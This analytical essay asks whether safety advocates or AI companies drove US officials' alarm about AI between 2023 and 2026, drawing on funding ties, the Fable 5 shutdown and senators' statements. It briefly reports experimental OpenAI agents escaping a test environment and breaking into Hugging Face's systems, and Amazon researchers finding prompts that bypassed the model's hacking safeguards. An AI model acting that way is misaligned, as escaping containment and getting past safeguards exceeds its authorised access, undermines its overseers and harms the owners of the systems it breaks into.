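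The contents of the signed order don't fit the explanation that safety advocates shaped officials' urgency, although one person familiar with the cancelled signing told Axios that the draft was "just something doomers wanted". The signed text doesn't mention extinction or machines escaping human control, and most of it directs agencies to defend their own computers. Safety advocates did want testing before release, but so did two of the three leading developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share models with the government long before Mythos.

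Outside pressure came too late to explain the draft. In the week of the planned ceremony, Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters called for mandatory testing in a letter organised by the conservative group Humans First. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risk, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. By then, officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording. The letter and poll may have made it easier for Trump to sign in June, but no account of his reasons includes this.

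Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI complained afterwards that companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily", California Insider reported. If safety advocates had secretly controlled the process, they would presumably have got a stronger order. In August an official said the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the government had still not published it when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it in October.

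Zuckerberg's influence grew that autumn. He proposed an AI accord to Trump at a state dinner for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then drafted it himself, according to reports summarised by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event for the accord but did not sign. Critics called RAND's drafting for Biden an influence operation, and by that standard Zuckerberg's was a larger one. We can't tell from either case how dangerous the president involved thought AI was.

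### Amazon's warning about Anthropic's model

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking, on 9 June. Amazon researchers found prompts that got past some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the officials sent him to Bessent, and that Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

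At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At about 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Late that afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter that barred foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. An American official confirmed the letter to reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut the models off for everyone.

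Anthropic, which had alarmed the White House in April, now argued that officials were overreacting. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also said that the demonstration Anthropic had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who agreed that the response was out of proportion. An official told Axios that rival models did not reach the level of Mythos.

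Amazon's call may have caused the shutdown, but the evidence is mixed. Anthropic had told the government about Fable's release several times, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected. Three days after the launch, officials demanded that Anthropic withdraw Fable, and the calls are the obvious change in between. But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials were also angry that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China.

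The government may have asked for the warning. A source told Politico that it had sought Amazon's feedback on the model, but Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon ran its tests in response. Jassy's call most likely gave already nervous officials a reason to act that week. He was in an awkward position to raise an alarm, since Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The other callers have not been identified, so it is unclear whether they included competitors who stood to gain.

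None of these accounts lists a safety group among the callers or mentions a fellow or think tank in the sequence of events. A message quoted by Willison (2026) notified Anthropic on 30 June that the controls were over. Anthropic had agreed to additional guardrails, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

By then intelligence agencies were also warning publicly that AI would soon enable serious cyberattacks. In a joint statement that month, covered in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, they wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies did not name a company, and they could have drawn on their own tests as well as on what developers had told them.

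### Weaknesses in encryption

The companies' advantage over outside advocates was greatest in December 2026. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Both companies told the American government about the weaknesses before telling the public, according to their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026).

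The NSA responded publicly on 2 December by advising an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also publicly called for faster migration. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the NSA's announcement referred to discoveries they had disclosed.

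Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government the same day, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been consulting closely with officials on what to disclose and when. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that the two developers also restricted access to their cryptographic research and moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

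Earlier fellows had worked at the cybersecurity agency and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so the safety network had at least some access to these institutions. But a fellow could not have warned them about a result that two companies were keeping secret. In 2023 anyone who had read the literature could tell a senator that AI might help make a bioweapon, but by late 2026 some of the most alarming facts came from models that only their developers could use.

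The agencies were already concerned, however. The government had approved its first post-quantum standards in 2024 because it feared that quantum computers would one day break older cryptographic methods. Anthropic and OpenAI gave officials a new reason to hurry, but told them that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

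## Money and people shared by the safety network and the companies

The safety network and the companies share money and people, which counts against the rival explanation's fifth premise, that the two are separate. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Its main donor bought shares in Anthropic, and one of its founders married Anthropic's president.

Ties like these could arise in at least three ways. The network could be an independent rival that puts money and people into the companies to restrain them. The companies could be using the network to send officials messages that would look self-interested coming from a lobbyist. Or the network and the companies could have grown out of the same circle of people who came to believe that AI might be catastrophic, some of whom then started companies while others made grants or went to Washington.

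| | Independent rival | Channel for the companies | Shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and seats | Give the network a say over the companies | Give the companies a say over the network | Run in both directions, often between old friends |
| A rule that would hurt the companies | The network supports it and the companies fight it | The network drops it | People disagree, but not according to who employs them |
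| What officials hear about the danger | The network warns and the companies reassure | The network repeats the companies' message | Both warn, without having to coordinate |

The safety network's relationship with AI companies could differ from one company to another. For example, it could be a rival to OpenAI and a close ally of Anthropic.

### Grants, shares and board seats

In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Dustin Moskovitz co-founded and ran, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The next year Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work with one other director. He served on the board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

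Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI bought no shares, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy said it expected the benefits to come mainly from the partnership. This is some evidence against an exchange of favours. Open Philanthropy wanted a say in how OpenAI developed the technology, as a rival would, but it also had friends there. It disclosed at the time that Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

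The Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community and many were effective altruists. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in the company that year and was a nonvoting observer on its board. By October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors, and Jason Matheny of RAND had just joined the trust that oversees the company. Anthropic hired Karnofsky, by then Daniela Amodei's husband, in early 2025.

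Like Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried donated to AI safety and had a stake in Anthropic. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million in the company before collapsing. The stake later sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

Muehlhauser and Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic, according to their employers, but Moskovitz did. He told Politico in 2023 that he would put any returns back into philanthropy. In early 2025, he and Cari Tuna moved the shares into a nonprofit so that they could not profit personally, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

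The transfer came too late to affect anyone's motives in 2023, and it may not have ended the financial link. If the nonprofit spends the proceeds on AI safety, the network will have more money whenever Anthropic's shares rise, even though Moskovitz and Tuna gain nothing.

Most of these ties fit poorly with the idea that the companies used advocates to speak for them. Before 2024 the documented money went mainly from the funders to the developers, and the board seats gave the funders' people a say in the companies. A company using advocates this way would more likely have been paying them. Still, an investor can promote a company's interests without taking orders from it, so the shares in Anthropic are a better reason for suspicion than the grant to OpenAI.

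### The statement on extinction

The May 2023 one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI is hard to credit to either the safety advocates or the companies. The Center for AI Safety organised it, and Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Open Philanthropy had given the Center $5.2 million in late 2022, so Moskovitz's money had gone to the organiser as well as to two of the three executives' companies.

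If the safety network was the companies' rival, its campaigners had got the companies to admit in public what their products might do. If it was a channel for the companies, they had used a nonprofit to make a commercial message look like science. Warnings of extinction make the products seem powerful and leave politicians less time for copyright or bias. If the two sides shared a belief, the center wrote down what the signatories already thought.

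The signatories' histories favour the explanation that they shared beliefs. In 2015, two years before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI any money, Altman gave the warning that Richard Blumenthal later quoted to him in the Senate. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. The statement proposed no law, so people who disagreed about licences could all sign it, and no company stood to gain from a particular rule. However, executives can sincerely fear a technology and still see a commercial advantage in saying so.

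Even if we knew why everyone signed, it would be hard to divide the credit for the statement's effect on officials, because neither the center nor the executives could have produced the same document alone. The center supplied the text and gathered the names. The executives' signatures made the statement shocking because they were warning about their own product.

The executives' signatures may have been harder to replace than the center's work organising the statement. The executives had other ways of reaching politicians, and Altman had described his worst fears to the Senate two weeks earlier. Without them, the center would have had a list of professors and campaigners, which a minister can more easily ignore. Rishi Sunak reportedly asked the company heads why they had signed, so the signatures seem to have mattered more to him than the organiser did, although the center had organised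 the statement he was asking about.

### Licences and the charge of self-interest

The 2023 dispute over licensing is a better test of whether the network was a channel for the companies' influence, because licensing could have helped or hurt them. Jeff Alstott of RAND was promoting licences before Altman endorsed them in the Senate. On 19 April he emailed a detailed proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he made this request because the proposal was not final. The proposal may be the unsigned licensing paper that resembles Alstott's testimony.

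Matheny also recommended licences, as did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that had received an Open Philanthropy grant for his work. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

A founder of Anthropic, the company with the closest personal ties to Open Philanthropy, rejected one of the network's main proposals. The head of OpenAI, whose board Karnofsky had left two years earlier, supported it. This split would be strange if Anthropic were directing the network, though one founder's tweet is not company policy. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the network was serving OpenAI. Anthropic declined to comment on the record when Politico asked about its policy goals in Washington.

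The two organisations disagreed about what to do, but not about the danger. Amodei warned senators about biological attacks in July, much as Alstott did in September. A senator who listened to both could have ended up unsure about licences but more worried about bioweapons. Shared beliefs would produce this pattern, which makes it especially hard to separate the safety network's influence on officials' urgency from the companies' influence.

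Deborah Raji and others argued that licences would help the leading companies. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, rejected that argument. He said that such rules would put extra costs on rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and that smaller firms would gain because they build less dangerous systems and would not need to comply.

Levine and Raji could both be right, because they were describing different competitors. A start-up that builds a small medical chatbot would not need a licence, but one that wanted to challenge OpenAI with a more powerful model would. OpenAI would already have the lawyers and safety staff to get a licence.

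Levine's denial of a financial motive is plausible. Moskovitz was worth nearly $19 billion and was giving large sums away, so it would have been odd for him to fund a campaign just to raise the value of one investment. But a sincere donor can still help a company, and sincere warnings can frighten a senator as much as cynical ones.

### Safety groups against Anthropic

By 2026 the network and OpenAI's leadership were on different sides. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million in the midterm elections to super PACs that opposed strict rules, while Anthropic gave $40 million to the pro-safety group Public First Action. These donations are evidence that the network was separate from OpenAI, but they suggest that it was not separate from Anthropic, since Public First Action was a safety group spending Anthropic's money.

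Anthropic was paying for warnings, while people from OpenAI were paying to defeat the candidates who repeated them. Some observers see little difference between the two sides. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) added gifts from OpenAI's leaders and from Anthropic together as spending by a small group of companies and investors that wants to decide how the government regulates it. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* described a fight over whether OpenAI or Anthropic should get to write the rules. Treating the two sides alike makes sense for someone worried about corporate money in elections, but it hides the difference that matters most in explaining why officials became afraid.

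The sharpest break between the network and Anthropic came that November. On the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which had collected Amodei's signature in 2023, began collecting signatures for *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed up AI. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

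The center accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such systems could escape human control. It also said that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally and had lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Anthropic replied that it was still trying to create a "race to the top on safety" by showing that careful companies can succeed. Moskovitz criticized Anthropic more mildly, saying that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

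The safety community attacked Anthropic in 2026, just before the largest share sale in history, which suggests that it was not the company's mouthpiece by then. But the quarrel is poor evidence that the two were separate in 2023, when the disputed events took place. Nolan writes that for most of its existence Anthropic counted the safety community among its closest allies.

Money may soon bring the safety network and the companies closer again. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as a favourite of Anthropic's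 executives that would likely handle much of the new giving.

In March 2026 Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, examined how donations from Anthropic's employees could affect the safety groups, in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Karnofsky had written that Anthropic's staff could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, claimed that Coefficient Giving would not fund her organisation because the funder served Anthropic's interests.

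If Anthropic's staff end up funding the groups that brief Congress, those groups could come to convey the company's views to lawmakers without anyone planning it, because donors tend to support people who already agree with them. The staff's wealth cannot have paid for the warnings of 2023.

### Accusations from 2025 and 2026

When David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025, he relied on a map of funders by the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. She had listed hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk, traced much of their money to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, and concluded that the movement was top-down, with no grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, the student who defended effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups used similar language but did not necessarily coordinate.

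Coefficient Giving has conceded that it supplies "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. A donor this large affects which groups survive, and so which warnings officials are likely to hear. Sacks went much further and inferred that the money had manufactured the fear, but the map of who paid the groups doesn't show whether anyone believed them.

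Some later estimates were less careful. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. In March, Transformer had valued the Anthropic co-founders' pledge at the same $37.8 billion, so the report seems to have counted all the money the founders might give to charity, including for malaria nets, as money for a campaign about AI. The $5.9 billion is also several times Weiss-Blatt's estimate for AI risk, so it probably includes spending on other causes.

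The New York Post, which publicised the Bull Moose report, also quoted the head of Build American AI, a group run by the super PAC Leading the Future, which Brockman helped to fund. According to *The Proxy Battle*, the Post did not mention this connection. Adelstein's point about rich donors applies here too, but readers who want to know who funds the warnings should know the same about the attacks on them.

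Pentagon officials were more interested in the movement's ideas than in its grants. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that effective altruism used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military into submission, according to Nolan and Forlini. He was probably talking about Anthropic, since a company that supplies AI models has leverage over the military and a think tank has little. If so, he was treating the movement and the developer as one. Nolan and Forlini do document an overlap, since many effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But their reasons for joining differed from those of the companies' investors, and their presence there is little evidence of who had briefed the Pentagon.

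In September 2026, Crozier of the Washington Examiner described the groups warning about AI as backed by Anthropic's "allies". An ally could be an employee, an investor or someone who merely shares the company's fears, and these people have very different interests in what a group tells officials.

An earlier dispute over journalism concerned the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that pays reporters to cover AI at outlets such as NBC and gets some of its money from the Future of Life Institute. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* suggested that the donors were shaping the news. The center replied that its fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy, and told Semafor, for *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, that a strict firewall separates funding from editing. It also refuses donations from leading AI developers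 and their employees, according to Transformer, which the center publishes. The Future of Life Institute may well want frightening stories about AI, but it is an odd ally for Anthropic, since the institute's chair, Tegmark, signed the statement calling the company unsafe.

The most detailed accusation came from the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI down. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into real systems. Two days later, Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require an off switch for advanced AI. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to help slow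 the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

Wang documented many connections between these people and effective altruism. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI safety. Steven Adler, the other leader, gave money to a super PAC that Anthropic indirectly funded. Anthropic was also among the top sources of donations to Lieu and to Jay Obernolte, who introduced his own AI bill the same day.

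A letter with so many signatures a week after the incident suggests that someone had prepared. Campaigners often have a text ready and wait for the right moment, so "premeditated" may be a fair description of the letter. But the campaigners did not make OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. Lieu justified his bill by pointing to the break-in, which he said proved the danger was "no longer theoretical". He had asked for a specific harm in 2024, and the break-in was one. The incident could have prompted both the bill and the letter. The donations don't prove influence either, because the donors may have picked politicians who already agreed with them.

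Adler is a good example of how wrong the inference can be. Wang presented Adler's donation as a link to Anthropic. A month later, Adler told Nolan that "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed.

### One funder and several possible persuaders

Even if every connection the critics have drawn is accurate, those connections don't show who persuaded a particular official. A chart of donations can link Moskovitz to Anthropic, RAND and the Horizon Institute, but it would look the same whether a senator had listened to Amodei, Alstott, a Horizon fellow or nobody on the chart.

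Inferring influence from affiliations can also get the order of events wrong. Matheny is a grantee of Open Philanthropy and a trustee of Anthropic, but he warned the Senate in March and April 2023 and joined the trust that September. A critic who looked only at his affiliations might count those warnings as the company's.

Horizon paid the salary of Blumenthal's fellow, who had previously worked at OpenAI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not tell Politico whether the fellow was helping with the senator's licensing plan and said that Blumenthal made his own decisions. If the fellow did make Blumenthal more afraid of AI, a researcher would credit the safety network if they sorted aides by who paid them, but OpenAI if they sorted aides by their last employer.

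## How to tell the two influences apart

To find out who made an official see AI as urgent, researchers can follow that official's beliefs over time, compare offices that had a fellow with offices that did not, and trace a phrase from one speaker to the next. These methods work better than sorting aides by who pays them. Some of the calculations below use invented numbers, labelled as such, because nobody has collected the real ones.

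### Mike Rounds and biological war

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by looking for evidence that each step happened. If a Horizon fellow made Mike Rounds afraid of AI, then the fellow must have told him about the danger, and Rounds must have been more worried afterwards than he was before the fellow arrived. If either of these did not happen, the claim is wrong.

A clue is useful only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. The likelihood ratio is the clue's probability under one explanation divided by its probability under the other, and a ratio of 1 means the clue is useless. For example, wet grass is not evidence of rain if the sprinkler runs every night, because the grass would be wet either way.

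In December 2023 Rounds told reporters that the thought of a biological war in which someone used AI to rapidly introduce "new biologics" kept him up at night. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Politico's article on effective altruists in Washington, called this one of the movement's favourite doomsday scenarios and said that Open Philanthropy and top AI companies funded two of his AI staffers. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic had given the Senate a similar warning in July, so Rounds could have got the idea from a company.

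The two staffers roughly cancel out as evidence, because the network paid for one and the companies helped pay for the other. In *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, came up with the idea for the company-funded programme and helped raise the money. The science society that ran it said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows were placed.

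Rounds may also have got the idea from his own staff. Axios' *Republican AI staffers to watch* (July 2023) listed his national security adviser as his aide to watch. A security specialist might well raise biological warfare without prompting from the network or the companies.

The table below compares the three explanations, and every percentage in it is invented. The calculation starts with equal probabilities for the three explanations, multiplies each by the chance that Rounds would have said what he did if that explanation were true, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

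| Main source of Rounds's worry | Starting probability | Chance he would describe a biological threat | Chance he would then speak of war, not lone attackers | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety network | 33% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| AI companies | 33% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| His own security staff | 33% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The network gets 60% for the biological threat because its members often talked about bioweapons. The word "war" matters because Amodei and Jeff Alstott of RAND had mostly warned that AI would let many more people, or even one person, carry out an attack. With these numbers, the network is one and a half times as likely as the companies to be the main source, but Rounds's own staff are more likely than either.

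The evidence is weak, because a small change to one guess reverses the ranking. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had told Rounds's subcommittee in April about bioweapons against which there were no reliable defences, which sounds more like war. If his testimony raises the network's 20% to 40%, the network comes first with 46%, followed by the staff with 38% and the companies with 15%.

A dated memo would be much better evidence. Suppose someone found a note on AI and biological war that the Horizon fellow gave Rounds before Rounds first mentioned the subject. For illustration, assume a 20% chance of finding such a note if the fellow persuaded him and a 1% chance if a company did. Finding it would then turn even odds into 20 to 1, or about a 95% chance that the fellow persuaded him. Political scientists call this kind of evidence a smoking gun. Finding it almost settles the matter, but not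 finding it means little, since most offices never publish their memos.

### Mitt Romney's fright

We know more about the order of events in Mitt Romney's case. In October 2023, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Alstott's Senate testimony had "landed with its intended audience". As evidence, it quoted Romney as saying that the testimony had underscored the fright in his soul.

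Before anyone testified, Romney said in his opening remarks that he was "more terrified" than hopeful and that "the frightening side has the edge", according to the official transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the hearing, spoke before him and warned that AI could help terrorists use unconventional weapons. She was already working on a plan to support AI that criminals could not easily abuse.

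Suppose it is equally likely that Romney was already afraid before the hearing and that the hearing made him afraid. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that there was a 70% chance he would sound terrified in his opening remarks if he was already afraid, but only a 5% chance if the hearing was the cause. The 5% allows for his having read the written testimony in advance. Terrified opening remarks are then 14 times as likely if he was already afraid, so they raise the probability that he was from 50% to 93%.

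Romney's remarks in August suggest that even that 5% is too high. At an event in Utah a month before the hearing, he called AI more of a threat than an opportunity, according to KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*. He said he had learned from "a briefing we received recently" that about 100 scientists could duplicate the smallpox pathogen, but that with AI a million people could. The same month, according to KUER's *Romney blames the noise makers for gridlock* (2023), he listed AI with climate change, China and the national debt as "extraordinary challenges".

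The claim that the hearing created Romney's fear therefore fails what political scientists call a hoop test, a condition that an explanation must meet to remain plausible. The safety network or the companies could still have frightened him earlier. He did not say who had given the smallpox briefing.

The clues conflict. Romney told the hearing he had received many briefings from "various luminaries in the technology community", which sounds more like chief executives than think-tank researchers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of that remark was 60% if the companies had alarmed him and 30% if the network had. The remark would then favour the company explanation by 2 to 1. But in August the only way he had heard of to rein in AI was to keep better track of who had the most powerful chips and keep them from certain countries. Safety advocates had been promoting chip tracking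 since the spring, so we might give this clue a 50% chance under the network explanation and 25% under the company one. The two ratios multiply to 1, so together the clues don't change the odds we started with.

The hearing might still have made Romney more afraid than he already was, as the word "underscored" suggests. If so, not every witness added to his fear. Dewey Murdick, who ran the Georgetown center funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, told the senators that AI might not make much difference to bioweapons because the necessary information was already easy to get. Romney also admitted he understood only about half of the witnesses' recommendations, so he may have been responding more to how worried they sounded than to their arguments.

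There is weak evidence that the alarm came from Romney rather than his staff. His prepared *Opening Statement* (Romney, 2023) began with the strength of American innovation and the threat of Chinese competition. Aides usually draft such statements, and an aide who had frightened Romney about AI would probably have started with the danger.

### Politico's article of December 2023

*DC vs. Silicon Valley* is the fullest account of the network's influence in Washington. Published on 30 December 2023, it described a "small army" of effective altruists dominating how the White House, Congress and think tanks approached AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers in AI and biosecurity told Politico that the network was skewing policymakers' discussion, and one called it "an epic infiltration".

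These researchers were well placed to notice fellows and grants spreading through their field, but they would have noticed this whether or not any senator became more afraid. Their accounts are therefore better evidence that the network was present than that it persuaded officials. Some also had a grievance, since they wanted officials to pay attention to other risks. However, several asked for anonymity because groups linked to effective altruism funded their employers. They had something to lose by talking, so they were less likely to be exaggerating for attention.

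Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to focus on catastrophic biological risks to win future grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large-scale threats began long before its first grant from the funder in 2016. If Connell is right, a senator could have heard the network's message from a biologist with no apparent connection to effective altruism, and counting fellows would not have revealed that influence.

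The article also quoted politicians whom the advocates had reached but not fully persuaded. Ted Lieu thought the advocates were sincere but wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate facial recognition. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, was "concerned about those existential things" but was more troubled by AI that already screened job applicants. Chuck Schumer heard people disagree about catastrophe at his October forum and concluded that "when it's that severe, we can't take the risk". He seems to have been moved by how bad the outcome would be, though its likelihood was unsettled.

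These cases matter because by late 2023 advocates were in contact with many senators who were not frightened about AI, as well as with those who were. A study that includes only the frightened senators will make the advocates look far more persuasive than they were.

### Comparing offices before and after a fellow arrives

A larger study could follow many Senate offices at once and measure the share of senators' public statements about AI that describe a catastrophe. In an invented example, that share rises from 10% to 30% in offices that take a fellow, and from 8% to 22% over the same period in offices that don't.

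Alarm rose by 20 points in offices with a fellow and by 14 points in offices without one. The apparent effect of the fellows is therefore the difference, 6 points, rather than the 20 points a simple before-and-after comparison would give. Subtracting one group's change from the other's, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if both groups of offices would have changed by the same amount without any fellows.

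Selection can break that condition. Suppose fellows have no effect, and a senator's alarm depends only on whether they sit on a committee that deals with AI. Senators on these committees hear more about the technology, so their alarm rises faster, and they are also more eager to take a fellow.

| Kind of office (invented numbers) | Alarmed statements before | Alarmed statements after | Share of offices with a fellow | Share of offices without a fellow |
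|---|---|---|---|---|
| On an AI committee | 11% | 34% | 75% | 25% |
| Not on an AI committee | 7% | 18% | 25% | 75% |

Three quarters of the offices with a fellow start at 11% and the rest at 7%, so their average is 10%. It later rises to 30%. The average for the offices without a fellow rises from 8% to 22%. The researcher finds the same 6-point effect, even though no fellow has influenced anybody.

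A researcher who knew about the committees could compare committee members only with each other, and the effect would disappear. This is impossible for unrecorded factors, such as a senator's private curiosity about AI. A partial check is to look at the year before the fellows arrived. If alarm was already rising faster in the offices that later took fellows, those offices were not comparable to the others.

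The method can also understate fellows' influence. In Adam Zelizer's experiments, the legislators he briefed influenced their officemates. If senators with fellows alarmed their colleagues in the same way, fellows also caused part of the 14-point rise in the other offices. If they caused 3 of those 14 points, their true effect would be 9 points.

Even a fair comparison would be imprecise because there are so few fellows. If ten offices had a fellow and 90 did not, and each office made 20 statements before and 20 after, the 6-point effect would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 14. The uncertainty would actually be larger, because statements by the same senator tend to resemble each other.

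A better comparison group may be the offices that also wanted an AI specialist but were turned down by a Horizon fellow. Many placements should have at least one such office, because most fellows receive more than one offer. Comparing these offices with the ones that got the fellow would remove much of the selection problem, but not all of it, because the fellow chooses between them. Horizon told Politico that it does not direct fellows to particular offices, but it presumably knows which offices made offers.

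The company-funded fellows would be harder to study this way, because they arrived in October 2023, the month of Rishi Sunak's speech about extinction and Joe Biden's executive order. If officials became more alarmed afterward, the speech or the order could have been the cause instead.

### When each influence strengthens the other

The two influences could also reinforce each other, though we have so far assumed that alarm has one main source. An executive's warning could make a fellow more credible, and a fellow could explain the warning to a confused senator. The table below gives the share of officials alarmed in an invented case where this happens.

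| | No company briefings | Company briefings |
|---|---|---|
| No fellows | 10% | 20% |
| Fellows | 15% | 40% |

Fellows and briefings together raise alarm by 30 points, from 10% to 40%, but each one's share depends on which we count first. If we count the fellows first, they add 5 points (from 10% to 15%) and the briefings add 25 (from 15% to 40%). If we count the briefings first, they add 10 points (from 10% to 20%) and the fellows add 20 (from 20% to 40%).

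Whether the companies or the safety network mattered more depends on which is counted first, even though the facts are the same. This is because 15 of the 30 points appear only when both influences are present, and whichever is counted second gets all 15.

Two methods treat the fellows and the briefings alike, and both put the briefings ahead. Averaging over both orders gives the fellows 12.5 points and the briefings 17.5, but it splits the joint 15 points equally based on a judgment about fairness rather than on evidence. The other method asks what would happen without each influence. Removing the briefings loses 25 points and removing the fellows loses 20, but these losses add up to 45 points, more than the whole rise, so they cannot be shares of it.

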